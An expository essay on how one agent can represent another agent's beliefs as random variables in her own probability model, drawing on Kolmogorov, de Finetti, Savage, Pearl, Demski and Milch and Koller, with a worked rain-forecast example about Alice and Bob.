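# Modelling another agent's knowledge inside one's own probability model

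## Probability models and the agents they describe

A probability model describes an uncertain situation mathematically. It lists the possible outcomes and assigns each a probability between 0 and 1. Most such models concern things without minds, such as dice or the weather, but people are often uncertain about what someone else knows. A poker player may want to know whether her opponent has guessed her hand, or a car buyer what the seller knows about the car. To reason about this with probabilities, an agent has to include the other agent's beliefs in her own model as another uncertain fact, along with the cards or the car's condition.

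Game theorists and economists routinely model one agent's knowledge inside another's probability model. Aumann (1999), in *Interactive epistemology II*, set out a formalism for what each player knows and believes about the world and about the other players' knowledge and beliefs. In this literature, an agent is any person or machine that takes in information and holds beliefs. We call the agent who owns the model the modeller, and the agent whose beliefs she represents the modelled agent. In our example, Alice is the modeller, Bob is the modelled agent, and the question is whether it will rain.

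### Outcomes, events and variables

Alice starts by modelling only the weather and the forecast, leaving Bob out. It will either rain this afternoon or not, and the forecast is either "wet" or "dry", so there are four possible outcomes: rain after "wet", rain after "dry", no rain after "wet", and no rain after "dry". These outcomes make up her outcome space. No two of them can both happen, and together they must cover everything she regards as possible.

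An event is a set of outcomes, and it occurs if the actual outcome is in the set. "It rains" is the set of the two outcomes in which it rains. *Foundations of the Theory of Probability* (Kolmogorov, 1950; German original 1933) illustrates this with two tosses of a coin. The outcomes are HH, HT, TH and TT, and the event that the second toss repeats the first is the set containing HH and TT.

For a finite list of outcomes, his axioms require every event to have a probability, a number that is not negative. The event that contains all the outcomes has probability 1. If two events have no outcome in common, the probability that one or the other occurs is the sum of their probabilities. So Alice only has to give each outcome a nonnegative weight and make the weights add up to 1. The probability of any event is then the sum of the weights of its outcomes.

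A random variable is a quantity whose value depends on the outcome. Formally, it is a function that assigns a number to each outcome. The number of heads in two coin tosses is a random variable that equals 2 at HH, 1 at HT and TH, and 0 at TT. Rain can also be treated as a random variable that equals 1 if it rains and 0 if it doesn't.

Kolmogorov remarks that what the outcomes stand for doesn't matter to the mathematics, but it matters a great deal to Alice. The possibilities and variables she distinguishes, together with the probabilities she gives them, make up her probabilistic ontology, meaning what exists in her model. So far it contains rain and a forecast but not wind or Bob, so she cannot use it to calculate a probability for either of those.

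What each possible state should include depends on the question. *A Model for Knowledge*, a textbook chapter on the logic of knowledge, works through a puzzle about children who can see mud on each other's foreheads but not on their own. Each state records whose forehead is muddy. It can leave out whether a child is a boy or a girl, which makes no difference to the puzzle. It can also leave out that all the children can see, as long as everybody takes this for granted. But if there is any doubt about whether one of them can see, the states must include that too, because it changes what the child can work out. Alice's states will likewise have to include whether Bob looked at the forecast, because she doesn't know whether he did.

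### Credences and evidence

The numbers in Alice's model are credences, that is, degrees of belief expressed as probabilities. If she is 80% confident of something, her credence in it is 0.8.

A probability can also be read as a long-run frequency rather than a credence. Kolmogorov had repeatable experiments in mind, in which an event with probability 0.3 is practically certain to occur in close to 30% of a long run of trials. *Probability is in the Mind*, an essay defending the credence reading, gives the example of a coin that you know is biased, though you don't know which way. The frequency reading rules out 0.5 as the probability of heads, because the coin is biased. As a credence, 0.5 is reasonable, since you have no more reason to expect heads than tails. The essay then describes a robot with sharp eyes and a good grasp of physics, which watches the toss and predicts the result with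 90% accuracy. The robot and the person give the same toss different probabilities, and neither has made a mistake. *Probability is in the Mind* also makes the much stronger claim that there is no "real probability" beyond such states of information, and some readers object that quantum physics is evidence against this. To model Bob, Alice needs only the weaker claim that two agents with different information can hold different credences and both be reasonable.

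A prior is an agent's credences before the evidence in question arrives. Alice's prior for rain is 0.3. The axioms do not determine that number, and philosophers disagree about what does. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Bayesian Epistemology*, subjective Bayesians allow any coherent prior, while objective Bayesians require more, such as an even spread of credence where there is no reason to favour one possibility. Alice may have taken her 0.3 from the rainfall records for the month, but the example uses it only as her starting point.

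She also believes that the forecast will be "wet" with probability 0.8 if it is going to rain and 0.2 if it is not. Multiplying her prior for rain or no rain by the probability of each forecast gives the probabilities of the four outcomes. For example, the probability that the forecast is "wet" and it rains is 0.3 × 0.8 = 0.24.

| | "wet" | "dry" | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rain | 0.24 | 0.06 | 0.30 |
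| No rain | 0.14 | 0.56 | 0.70 |
| Total | 0.38 | 0.62 | 1.00 |

Now suppose she looks, and the forecast is "wet". The standard rule for changing credences is conditioning, and the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy breaks it into simple steps. First, every outcome that the evidence excludes drops to zero, which removes the whole "dry" column. Then the remaining weights grow by a common factor until they add up to 1 again. Alice divides 0.24 and 0.14 by their sum:

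P(rain given "wet") = 0.24 / 0.38 = 0.63

After a "dry" forecast, the same procedure gives 0.06 / 0.62, or 0.10. Bayes' theorem is this calculation with the 0.24 written out as 0.8 × 0.3. The forecast is right four times in five whatever the weather, but "wet" raises Alice's probability of a wet afternoon only to 0.63, rather than 0.8, because dry afternoons are more common. In a hundred days like this one, she expects 24 correct "wet" forecasts and 14 false alarms.

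Before Alice looks, her later credence is a random variable, because it depends on an outcome she does not yet know. It equals 0.63 with probability 0.38 and 0.10 with probability 0.62. Kolmogorov likewise defines conditional probability after an experiment as a random variable. The average of Alice's later credence is 0.24 + 0.06 = 0.3, which is the credence she began with. This is straightforward for her own credence, but whether Bob's credence can enter her model in the same way, as what one may call a belief variable, takes more argument.

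The probabilities an agent should assign depend on exactly what the agent has learned. If someone is dealt two cards from a deck containing only the aces and twos of hearts and spades, there are six possible hands. If you learn that the hand contains at least one ace, five hands remain, and one of them is the pair of aces, so the pair has probability 1/5. If you learn that the hand contains the ace of spades, three hands remain and the pair has probability 1/3. *Probability is in the Mind* uses this example to show that these probabilities belong to states of information and not to cards. A model of another person's beliefs must therefore include more than "he knows there is an ace", which doesn't fully describe what he learned.

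### Information, credence and knowledge

An agent's evidence divides the possible outcomes into groups whose members the agent cannot tell apart. Once Alice has seen "wet", for example, she cannot tell the outcome with rain from the one without, but she can tell both from any outcome in the "dry" column. This division is called an information partition, and its groups are called cells. Each outcome belongs to exactly one cell. Kolmogorov had already called such a division an experiment, because carrying out an experiment means finding out which cell the actual outcome lies in.

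*A Model for Knowledge* gives an example with a deck of three cards, A, B and C. Two players take one card each and the third stays face down, so there are six possible deals. A player who holds A cannot tell the deal in which her opponent has B from the deal in which he has C, so those two deals form one cell of her partition. Her partition has three cells, one for each card she might hold. Her opponent's partition also has three cells, but it groups the six deals by his card instead of hers.

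Bob can now come into the model. Alice adds one more fact to her list, whether Bob saw the forecast, and her four outcomes become eight. Bob's partition has three cells:

- He saw "wet". The cell has two outcomes, one with rain and one without.
- He saw "dry". Again there are two outcomes, one with rain and one without.
- He did not see the forecast. This cell has four outcomes, since neither the weather nor the forecast is settled for him.

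The division relies on the assumption, usually harmless, that if Bob missed the forecast, he knows that he missed it. The economist Samet studied agents who are unaware of their own ignorance and found that their information does not form a partition.

The partition helps to distinguish several things people mean when they say that Bob "knows" something. Having information means being in one cell and not another. Knowing an event means being in a cell where every outcome belongs to that event. If Bob has seen "wet", he knows that the forecast is "wet", but he does not know that it will rain, because his cell still contains an outcome without rain. There is no cell in which he knows whether it will rain. The definition also implies that he knows every logical consequence of his information, whether or not he has worked it out.

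Yet the forecast is clearly useful to Bob in a way that credence can express and knowledge in this strict sense cannot. Credence is how an agent spreads belief over the outcomes inside the cell, which the partition does not determine. When Alice sees "wet", her credence rises from 0.3 to 0.63. Someone who started from 0.5 and trusted the forecast equally would rise to 0.8 on the same information. Aumann therefore gives each player a partition and, at each state, a probability distribution. To link the two, he requires that a player who knows an event gives it probability 1, and that every player knows what probabilities he himself assigns.

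The first of those conditions does not hold in reverse. A man who becomes completely sure of rain whenever he reads "wet" has credence 1, but by Alice's figures he will be wrong on 0.14 / 0.38, or about 37%, of those days. Even on the days he is right, he does not know that it will rain, because his information is compatible with a dry afternoon. Only truths can be known in this framework, because the actual outcome always lies in the agent's own cell, so whatever holds throughout the cell is true. According to Hájek and Lin (2017), philosophy has a similar division, with traditional epistemology concentrating on knowledge and belief and Bayesian epistemology on credences. For Alice's purposes, Bob's credence mostly matters more than his knowledge, because people decide whether to take an umbrella without knowing that it will rain.

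### Two senses of "measurable"

Suppose somebody asks whether Bob's belief is measurable. A mathematician and an experimenter will hear different questions.

In mathematics, a set of outcomes is measurable if it belongs to the collection of sets to which the model assigns probabilities. With eight outcomes there are only 256 sets, so Alice can include them all. Choosing the collection takes more care when there are infinitely many outcomes. On the number line, for example, Kolmogorov begins with intervals and finite combinations of intervals, then enlarges the collection until it also contains every set that can be built from countably many of its members. For a random variable, the outcomes at which its value is below *a* must form a measurable set for every number *a*. Otherwise, "the value is below *a*" would have no probability.

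To an experimenter, a quantity is measurable if its value can be found by observation. Kolmogorov saw that a set can be measurable in the mathematical sense without being observable. He writes that the sets he adds when he enlarges the collection are generally "merely ideal events to which nothing corresponds in the outside world". For example, if a point is picked at random on a line, the event that its position is a rational number has a probability in the model. No ruler could settle whether the event occurred, because every interval that a ruler can mark off contains both rational and irrational numbers. Kolmogorov held that one can still use such events to derive the probability of something observable without contradiction.

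A model can also lack a probability for something that is easy to observe. Anyone can see the colour of Bob's umbrella, but Alice's model has no probability for it because colour is not in her ontology.

The experimenter's property is better called "identifiable", which leaves "measurable" for the mathematician's. A quantity is identifiable if observations could, at least in principle, determine it. For example, if two lamps share one electricity meter, the meter shows only their total power use. One can assign a probability to every way of dividing that total between the lamps, so the division is measurable, but even years of readings from that meter will not reveal it. A second meter on one of the lamps would make the division identifiable. Whether a quantity is identifiable therefore depends partly on what one can observe.

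Alice may need very little effort to assign a probability distribution to Bob's belief. Her doing so is not evidence that she could ever find out what he believes.

### Bob and the umbrella

Bob is about to leave the house and may carry an umbrella. Alice will see whether he does, but she cannot see whether he has read the forecast or what he made of it. Adding the umbrella turns her eight outcomes into sixteen, and the table above gives only how probability is divided across rain or no rain and "wet" or "dry". She still has to specify how likely Bob is to have seen the forecast and how likely he is to take an umbrella given each thing he might believe. A response rule would specify the second of these.

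Bob's umbrella is not enough for Alice to conclude that he saw "wet" and that she should therefore expect rain. He may carry an umbrella everywhere, or he may have missed the forecast and looked at the clouds, which are not in Alice's model.

Alice must answer three questions before she can infer anything from the umbrella. Can Bob's belief be a variable in her model, as the rain is? What must she specify about Bob to give that variable definite probabilities? What connects his belief to anything she can see?

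## When another agent's belief can be an event in one's own model

Alice can easily include rain in her model, because "it rains" is a set of outcomes and her model assigns probabilities to such sets. "Bob's credence in rain is 0.63" is instead a statement about a function. Bob's credence function takes an event and returns a number, which for rain is 0.63. Alice has a credence function too, but her table lists only weather and forecasts, so it includes neither function.

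The difference matters when she wants to learn from Bob. She can't condition on "Bob's credence in rain is 0.63" until she has decided in which outcomes he would have that credence, because otherwise she doesn't know which outcomes to rule out.

### Turning a belief into an event

Suppose Alice uses the same credence function for Bob in every outcome, and it gives rain 0.63. Then the statement "Bob's credence in rain is 0.63" is true in every outcome, so it has probability 1 and conditioning on it excludes nothing. If she had picked a function that gives rain some other number, the statement would be false in every outcome and have probability 0. Either way, she could never learn anything from what Bob believes.

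So she has to let Bob's credences vary with the outcome. For each outcome ω, she specifies the credence in rain that Bob would have if ω were the actual one. Call this number B(ω). B assigns a number to each outcome, so it is a random variable, and it is the belief variable for Bob and rain. "Bob's credence in rain is *p*" then translates into the set of outcomes at which B equals *p*, and Alice can condition on that set like any other:

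P(rain given B = *p*) = P(rain and B = *p*) / P(B = *p*)

In the simplest version of the example, Bob is certain to see the forecast, starts from Alice's prior and trusts the forecast as much as she does. The event "B = 0.63" is then the "wet" column of her table.

In *Meaning and Agency*, Abram Demski (2023) discusses what it takes for one agent to regard another as an agent. The essay's central formula gives the condition under which Alice, whose probability function is P1, would adopt the belief of Bob, whose probability function is P2, on learning it. In the formula, Alice conditions on "P2(X) = p", written in quotation marks. The quotation marks stand for "a translation into P1's event algebra", the collection of events to which Alice assigns probabilities. Demski suggests imagining that Alice at first sees Bob's beliefs as just some random variable. Interpreting that variable as a probability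 distribution is an extra step.

One commenter on the essay found it easier to picture P1 and P2 as two distributions over the same outcomes, with Alice endorsing Bob's view of X when P1(X) = P2(X). The commenter noticed that Demski's formula instead treats Bob's having a belief as an event of the same type as X, as if Alice were modelling Bob as an agent inside her own outcome space. They thought this was correct but also "kind of the hard part". Demski agreed that something has to turn a mathematical statement from outside Alice's outcome space into an event inside it, and compared the quotation marks to a Gödel encoding. He also defended the asymmetry of his version, arguing that an agent who could endorse only opinions identical to her own could never improve.

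The logician Kurt Gödel faced a similar mismatch in arithmetic, whose statements are about numbers, not formulas. He gave every formula a code number, so a statement about formulas, such as "this formula has a proof", became a statement about numbers, which arithmetic could express.

Gödel could have numbered formulas in many other ways without changing anything important, but Alice's translation is a claim about Bob, and she can get it wrong. Suppose Bob has confused the "wet" and "dry" icons in his weather app. His credence is then 0.63 when the forecast is "dry" and 0.10 when it is "wet". If Alice knows about the confusion and learns that his credence is 0.63, her own should fall to 0.10. She can't tell from Bob's credence function alone whether he has confused the icons, so she has to know how his beliefs come about. In Demski's own example, Bob looks at a coin after it has landed, and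 Alice treats his near-certainty as evidence about the coin because she knows that his beliefs have become correlated with it.

### The objection to probabilities of probabilities

After this translation, Alice can write P(B = 0.63) = 0.38. This is a second-order probability, meaning a probability of a probability. Two of the main developers of the subjective theory of probability gave reasons to distrust second-order probabilities.

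The Italian statistician Bruno de Finetti held that a probability is only somebody's degree of expectation. In a 1974 preface, he wrote "PROBABILITY DOES NOT EXIST" and compared belief in objective probability to belief in phlogiston, the cosmic ether, and fairies and witches. Bayesian Spectacles' *Probability Does Not Exist (Part III)* reproduces the passage. According to Berkovitz's *On de Finetti's instrumentalist philosophy of probability*, de Finetti assigned probabilities only to events that one could verify, and rejected the idea that a credence is a guess about some objective probability. On this view, it makes no sense to ask how probable it is that a coin's true probability of heads is 0.6, because the coin has no true probability to verify.

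People feel sure of some of their probabilities and unsure of others. In *Foundations of Statistics*, Savage (1972) complained that his own theory did nothing to make this distinction less vague. He thought that expressing the unsureness as a second probability, spread over the possible values of the first, met "insurmountable difficulties", and he credited the main one to Max Woodbury.

A suspicious coin shows what the difficulty is. Suppose you got the coin from a crooked gambler. You give 80% to its being fair, 10% to its landing heads with probability 0.6, and 10% to its landing heads with probability 0.4. What are the chances of heads on the next toss? You have to average:

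0.8 × 0.5 + 0.1 × 0.6 + 0.1 × 0.4 = 0.5

You would bet on that toss exactly as you would on an ordinary coin. Savage calls the average a composite probability. You brought in second-order probabilities because a single number seemed too crude, but you end up with a single number again. He also saw no natural place to stop, because if you can be unsure about first-order probabilities, you can be unsure about second-order ones too, and so on. This gives an endless hierarchy, and even the whole hierarchy would have a composite probability.

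Second-order uncertainty does make a difference over several tosses. Savage mentions a trick penny that always lands the same way, though you don't know which. The probability of heads on the first toss is 0.5, as with a fair coin, but the probability of two heads in a row is also 0.5, rather than 0.25. De Finetti could account for this without any unknown probabilities. His representation theorem shows that if someone thinks the order of heads and tails in an indefinitely long run of tosses makes no difference, their credences about the tosses are the same as if they came from averaging over an unknown bias. Hintikka describes the theorem as de Finetti's solution to a problem that his subjectivism had led him into, and Savage found it a satisfactory analysis. The unknown bias is then a convenient summary of credences about sequences of tosses, which anyone can observe.

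### Whose credence it is

The objection is strongest when the inner probability is meant to be a "true" one, or the agent's own present credence. If Alice's credence in rain is 0.3 and she knows this, the probability that her credence is 0.3 is 1. If she says that her credence is equally likely to be 0.2 or 0.4, she will still bet on rain at 0.3, and it is hard to see what would make 0.4 her real credence. I don't think the objection is conclusive even here, because people can be mistaken about their own beliefs, as cases of implicit bias suggest. But in such cases a person treats part of her own mind much as she would treat somebody else's.

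Bob's credence in rain is a fact about Bob. He reads the forecast at noon and forms a credence of 0.63, whatever Alice thinks. If it rains at three, Alice's credence in rain goes to 1, but it is still true that Bob's credence at noon was 0.63.

Woodbury's averaging argument also no longer holds. The average of Bob's possible credences is Alice's best estimate of his credence, but she has no general reason to adopt it as her own credence in rain. In the simplest version of the example, both happen to be 0.3. But if Bob's prior is 0.5, his credence is 0.8 after "wet" and 0.2 after "dry". Weighted by Alice's probabilities for "wet" and "dry", the average is 0.38 × 0.8 + 0.62 × 0.2 = 0.43, while her own credence in rain is still 0.3.

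The spread of Bob's possible credences still matters when Alice knows their average. Suppose Bob takes an umbrella only when his credence in rain is above one half. If Alice used only the average of 0.3, she would predict that he never takes one. Using the two possible values and their probabilities, she predicts that he takes one on 38% of days.

De Finetti's demand for verifiable events is also less of an obstacle than it looks. Berkovitz quotes him as saying that a person's opinions are "not directly observable" but can be tested through the person's decisions, which are. Bob's credence can therefore be tested indirectly, whereas de Finetti thought the "true" probability of heads did not exist at all. How well such tests work is a separate question. Savage's endless hierarchy is harder to dismiss, because Bob may have beliefs about Alice's beliefs, and she may have beliefs about those.

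The same is true of Alice's own later credence, which was a random variable before she looked at the forecast. Later subjectivists have been fairly willing to allow such cases. Skyrms (2006), in *Diachronic Coherence and Radical Probabilism*, studies how degrees of belief should fit together over time and finds it easier to justify the addition rule for probabilities of probabilities than for ordinary ones.

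### Pearl's first-order reading

The computer scientist Judea Pearl thought that one could keep the useful part of second-order probability without adding anything to ordinary probability theory. His 1987 workshop paper, *Do We Need Higher-Order Probabilities and, If So, What Do They Mean?*, begins with the difficulties. He imagines a thermometer in the mind that measures how certain we are of propositions, and asks what it would mean to point it at the reading of another thermometer.

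His answer is that "P(A) = p" reports an event. Somebody carried out the mental procedure of assessing A and got the result p. The event is private, but it happens just as a laboratory measurement does. The outer and inner brackets in P[P(A) = p] therefore both contain events, so the expression is well formed.

Pearl still has to explain why the result should be uncertain, given that the procedure might always produce the same answer. He borrows de Finetti's idea that an assessment is uncertain when it depends heavily on other unsettled events, which Pearl calls contingencies. In one of his examples, a football team's chance of winning depends on whether the league suspends its star player (probability 0.6), whether the field is dry (0.7) and whether the players will get a bonus (0.2). The probability of a win is 0.7 in the best case, with the star playing on a dry field for a bonus, and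 0.4 in the worst. Weighting all eight combinations of these facts by their probabilities gives an overall probability of 0.53, and the assessments vary around this figure with a standard deviation of 0.078.

That spread follows from the probabilities of suspensions, fields, bonuses and wins, which are all ordinary events, so nobody had to assign a second-order probability. New evidence also changes the spread in the ordinary way. If a committee member says that the star will play, and the weather report favours a wet field by four to one, the probability of a win rises to 0.556 and the standard deviation falls to 0.063. Pearl concludes that probabilities of probabilities add nothing to the representation of uncertainty, since the original model already contains the information.

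On this reading, "Bob's credence in rain is 0.63" is a statement about the forecast. Given that Bob saw the forecast and reasons as he does, his credence is 0.63 exactly when the forecast is "wet", and Alice already has a probability for that forecast.

One problem with Pearl's account, which he discusses, is that the spread depends on which events count as contingencies. Suppose a hidden bell will ring if and only if a coin lands heads. If the bell counts, the assessment of heads will become 1 or 0, depending on whether it rings, so we seem to have lost all confidence in the figure of 0.5. Yet most people would say that learning about the bell doesn't change how sure they are. Pearl therefore excludes the consequences of the event in question and counts mainly its direct causes. He also denies that confidence depends on which observations are expected. A doctor should not become more confident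 in a diagnosis just because the patient refuses to answer questions.

Alice doesn't face this choice about Bob, because the events that matter are the ones he observes. Pearl wanted to explain how confident one person is in her own assessment, whereas Alice wants to know what Bob will think after he has observed something. If Bob can hear the bell, his credence in heads will be 1 or 0, and her variable for his belief must have those values, even though the bell is a consequence of the toss. If he can't hear it, she should leave the bell out.

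### A logic that contains belief statements

In *Probabilistic Models for Agents' Beliefs and Decisions*, Milch and Koller (2013) formalize this way of thinking in a language they call probabilistic epistemic logic. Every belief statement in the language is an event, and they give an algorithm for calculating its probability.

A model in this logic has a set of states, which are the same as Alice's outcomes, and random variables defined on them. Each agent has an indistinguishability relation, which links two states if the agent's observations do not distinguish them. Milch and Koller require this to be an equivalence relation, so it divides the states into the cells of an information partition. Agents can make observations in several stages and never forget them, so states they can tell apart at one stage remain distinguishable later.

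The last ingredient is one probability distribution over the states, which all the agents share. This is the common prior. To find Bob's credences at a given state *s*, take the cell of his partition that contains *s* and condition the common prior on it:

Bob's probability for state *t*, at *s* = P(*t* given Bob's cell at *s*)

Bob therefore has a different credence function in each cell. Another agent who doesn't know which cell Bob is in will be uncertain about his beliefs.

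The logic expresses beliefs with an operator, which we can write as Bel(Bob, φ, *r*). It means that Bob gives the statement φ a probability of at least *r*. It is true at a state if Bob's probabilities for all the states where φ holds add up to at least *r*. A conditional version expresses the probability that Bob gives to φ given ψ, and it counts as false if Bob gives ψ probability zero.

Here is the rain example when Bob surely saw the forecast, with φ as "it rains" and *r* as 0.5.

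| State | Probability | Bob's credence in rain | Bel(Bob, rain, 0.5) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rain, "wet" | 0.24 | 0.63 | true |
| No rain, "wet" | 0.14 | 0.63 | true |
| Rain, "dry" | 0.06 | 0.10 | false |
| No rain, "dry" | 0.56 | 0.10 | false |

At either "wet" state, Bob's cell contains both "wet" states, so his credence in rain is 0.63, the same as Alice's would be after "wet". At the "dry" states it is 0.10. The belief statement is true at the two "wet" states, which have a total probability of 0.38. The belief variable is therefore 0.63 with probability 0.38 and 0.10 with probability 0.62. Alice's credence after looking could take the same two values, so the average is again 0.3.

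The statement inside the operator can itself be a belief statement. For example, if Carol has not seen the forecast, the model can include her probability that Bob assigns rain a probability of at least 0.5. Her probability is 0.38 in all four states, because she cannot tell them apart.

Bob's partition shows that his credence is the same at both "wet" states, but the value 0.63 comes from Alice's table, which the model also uses for Bob because it assumes a common prior. Milch and Koller acknowledge that this assumption is controversial. It allows agents to disagree to any extent if their observations differ enough, but listing all the observations that led to the disagreement may be impractical. The alternative they consider is to represent uncertainty about each agent's distribution explicitly. The modeller must then decide whether to include one agent's distribution over another's distribution,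 and how many further levels to add.

### Adding beliefs to a Bayesian network

Checking states one by one works for the rain example, but the number of states grows exponentially with the number of variables. Thirty yes-or-no variables produce more than a billion states. Milch and Koller therefore represent the common prior as a Bayesian network, a diagram with a node for each variable and arrows to that node from the variables it directly depends on, called its parents. Each node has a table that gives the probability of each of its values for every combination of its parents' values. Alice's network has a rain node, where rain has probability 0.3, and an arrow from it to a forecast node, whose table gives "wet" probability 0.8 if it rains and 0.2 if it doesn't.

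An observation set represents each agent's information by listing the variables whose values the agent has seen. An agent cannot distinguish two states that agree on every variable in its set. Bob's observation set contains only the forecast. Specifying this set makes it common knowledge which variables he has seen, though extra nodes can represent doubt about that.

Their algorithm takes a statement in the logic and adds a node to the network that is true when the statement is true and false otherwise. What it does depends on the form of the statement:

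- For a basic statement such as "it rains", the new node has one parent, the variable in question, and is true when that variable has the stated value.
- For "not φ", the algorithm first makes a node for φ and then adds one with the opposite value. For "φ or ψ", it makes a node for each part and adds one that is true when at least one part is.
- For "Bob gives φ at least *r*", it first makes a node for φ. It then finds out which of Bob's observations are relevant to φ, and makes those the parents of the new node. For each combination of values that Bob might have observed, it calculates the probability of φ by ordinary inference in the network. If the result is at least *r*, the new node is true for that combination, and otherwise it is false.

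To add "Bob gives rain a probability of at least 0.5", the algorithm makes a node for "it rains" and finds that the forecast is relevant. It then runs the network once for each forecast. With the forecast set to "wet", the probability of rain is 0.63, so the belief node is true. With "dry", it is 0.10, so the node is false. Because the forecast fully determines the node, Alice is uncertain about Bob's belief only if she doesn't know which forecast he saw.

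Alice can now use the node like any other. The network gives it a probability of 0.38. If she learns that Bob gives rain a probability of at least 0.5, she sets the node to true, and her own probability of rain rises from 0.3 to 0.63. This is the translation needed for the statement in Demski's quotation marks. It turns a statement about Bob's credence function into an event that Alice can condition on.

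Milch and Koller prove that the algorithm gives the right answers. It always adds new nodes below existing ones, so adding a node never changes the probabilities of the existing variables. They then only need to check that the entries in the new node's table match the logic's definition of belief. This is immediate for basic statements, and they build up from these to more complicated ones.

The method still takes a lot of computation when many observations matter. If ten yes-or-no observations are relevant to a belief, the algorithm has to consider 1,024 combinations, and every further observation doubles the number. Many observations turn out to be irrelevant, however, which reduces the work. Milch and Koller applied the method to an international-crisis scenario in which one agent had observed five variables. Only two of them were relevant to the agent's belief, so the new node needed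 a table with four combinations, and the agent held the belief in one of them. The probability that the agent held the belief was 0.16 at first and rose to 0.8 when they entered another fact as evidence.

### When simulated beliefs go wrong

The algorithm calculates Bob's credence as a number before comparing it with *r*. Some modellers instead nest one random program inside another, using a language such as Church. The outer program simulates the weather and the forecast. For each simulated forecast, an inner program simulates Bob's view of the weather. Church has no built-in way to state a probability, so the modeller runs the program many times and counts how often an event happens.

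This works well for an ordinary probability. With 10,000 independent runs, the chance that the observed frequency is off by more than 0.02 is below one in a thousand, and more runs reduce the error further. The same isn't always true of beliefs.

Suppose Alice asks whether Bob gives rain a probability of at least 0.1. After a "dry" forecast his credence is 0.06 / 0.62, or 0.0968, which I have been rounding to 0.10. So the answer is no after "dry" and yes after "wet", and the probability that he does is 0.38. Now suppose the inner program estimates Bob's credence from 100 simulated afternoons each time it runs. After a "dry" forecast, about half of these estimates will include ten or more rainy afternoons, and the program will wrongly return yes. The outer program will then report a probability of about 0.69 instead of 0.38, however many times it runs.

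With 10,000 simulated afternoons, the inner program still gets the answer wrong on about one "dry" day in seven. Larger samples will eventually fix this case, because 0.0968 is a little below 0.1, but they don't help when the credence is exactly at the threshold. If Bob's credence is exactly one half and Alice asks whether it is below one half, the estimate will fall on the wrong side about half the time, even with a huge sample. A small error in estimating an ordinary probability remains a small error in the answer, but here it can turn a yes into a no.

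The errors can also build up when agents simulate each other. Suppose two friends want to meet but haven't agreed on which of two equally good bars to go to. One of them simulates the other's choice, and by chance the first bar comes up in 51% of the runs, so she leans towards it. When she simulates her friend's response to this, the simulated friend leans further, and after enough rounds she is almost certain that they will meet there. If she started again, she might become just as certain about the second bar. If both friends reasoned like this, they would miss each other about half the time, despite each being almost sure of meeting. An explicit calculation would keep the probability of each bar at 50%.

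## What must be said about the other agent

Alice might want to know what the people next door think about the rain. To turn this into a random variable, she must specify which agent she means, the time, and the agent's evidence, prior and rule for revising beliefs. If she leaves any of these open, several different functions fit the same words, and she should respond differently to learning the value of each.

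Once she has settled all five for Bob, and the rule is conditioning, his credence in rain at an outcome ω is

B(ω) = Q(rain given Bob's cell at ω)

Milch and Koller use the same rule, except that here Q is Bob's own prior, which may differ from Alice's. Bob's cell depends on what he has observed by the chosen time.

### Which neighbour, and at what time

Suppose Bob and Carol both live next door and share Alice's prior and her trust in the forecast. Bob reads the forecast at noon and Carol never does. At one o'clock, "my neighbour's credence in rain" is either 0.63 or 0.10, depending on the forecast, if the neighbour is Bob, and 0.3 in every outcome if the neighbour is Carol.

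Now Alice learns that her neighbour's credence is below one half. If she means Bob, the forecast must have been "dry", and her own credence should fall to 0.10. If she means Carol, she has learned nothing. She could also mean the couple jointly, but then she needs a way to combine their two credences into one, which is a separate problem.

Bob's credence also changes during the day. At eleven it is 0.3 whatever the forecast turns out to be, and at one it is 0.63 or 0.10. By four he can see whether it rained at three, so his credence is 1 with probability 0.3 and 0 with probability 0.7. If Alice wants to predict whether he takes an umbrella when he leaves at one, she needs the variable for his credence at one.

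Milch and Koller therefore label every belief statement with an agent and a stage of observation. In their crisis scenario, Iraq considers building a missile that can carry anthrax. They want to know whether Iraq believes, with probability at least 0.3, that if it starts work on the missile, the United States will become at least 90% sure that Iraq has acquired anthrax. The English question mentions no times, so to write it in their logic they have to choose a stage for each country. They place Iraq after its decision about buying anthrax, and the United States at the point where its satellites would have shown any fire at an old Iraqi weapons plant.

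The choice of stage can matter a lot. In one version of the scenario, the United States begins with a credence of 0.8 that its anthrax vaccine works. At the next stage, its credence remains at least 0.8 only if there has been no fire. A fire suggests that Iraq has begun work on the missile, which would be irrational unless Iraq had found the vaccine ineffective.

### What Bob has seen

So far Bob has always read the forecast, and everybody has known it. Putting the forecast in his observation set builds this in. If Alice isn't sure whether he looked, Milch and Koller would have her add two nodes to the network:

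- An "observes" node is true if Bob looked at the forecast and false if he didn't.
- An "observed value" node has arrows from the forecast and from the "observes" node. If he looked, it has the same value as the forecast. If he didn't, its value is "unknown".

Bob's observation set then contains these two nodes but not the forecast. If it still contained the forecast, he would know the forecast even on days when he hadn't looked. He always knows whether he looked, and Alice knows that he knows, but she can't tell whether he did.

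Suppose he looks with probability 0.5, independently of the weather and the forecast. His credence now has three possible values:

| What Bob saw | Probability | Bob's credence in rain |
|---|---|---|
| "wet" | 0.5 × 0.38 = 0.19 | 0.63 |
| Nothing | 0.50 | 0.30 |
| "dry" | 0.5 × 0.62 = 0.31 | 0.10 |

This variable differs from the one Alice would use if she were certain that Bob had looked, and she should draw different conclusions from it. If she learns that his credence is below one half, he may have seen "dry" or nothing. Those two rows have a total probability of 0.81, including 0.18 from rainy afternoons, so her credence in rain should fall to 0.18 / 0.81 = 0.22. If she had been certain that Bob had looked, it would have fallen to 0.10.

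Whether Bob looks can also depend on other things in the model. Perhaps he looks on 80% of the days when rain is coming, because the sky is already dark, but on only 40% of the other days. Then he misses the forecast on 0.06 + 0.42 = 0.48 of all days, and it rains on 0.06 / 0.48 = 0.125 of those. His credence in rain after not looking would therefore be 0.125 instead of 0.30, because his not looking is itself evidence about the weather.

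### Where he started and how he revises

In the earlier case where Bob is certain to see the forecast but starts from a probability of 0.5, he ends up at 0.8 after "wet" or 0.2 after "dry".

Alice now learns that Bob's credence is 0.8. In her model, this is true in exactly the outcomes where the forecast is "wet", so she should update her own prior on that forecast rather than adopt Bob's credence. "Wet" is four times as likely before a rainy afternoon as before a dry one, so learning it multiplies anybody's odds on rain by four. Bob's odds go from 1:1 to 4:1. Alice's go from 3:7 to 12:7, so her credence should rise to 0.63.

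She can only do this if she knows what his starting point was. Suppose she learns that his credence is 0.5, but she knows neither his prior nor whether he looked. There are at least three ways he could have got there:

- His prior is 0.5 and he saw nothing. Alice should stay at 0.3.
- His prior is 0.2 and he saw "wet". Alice should rise to 0.63.
- His prior is 0.8 and he saw "dry". Alice should fall to 0.10.

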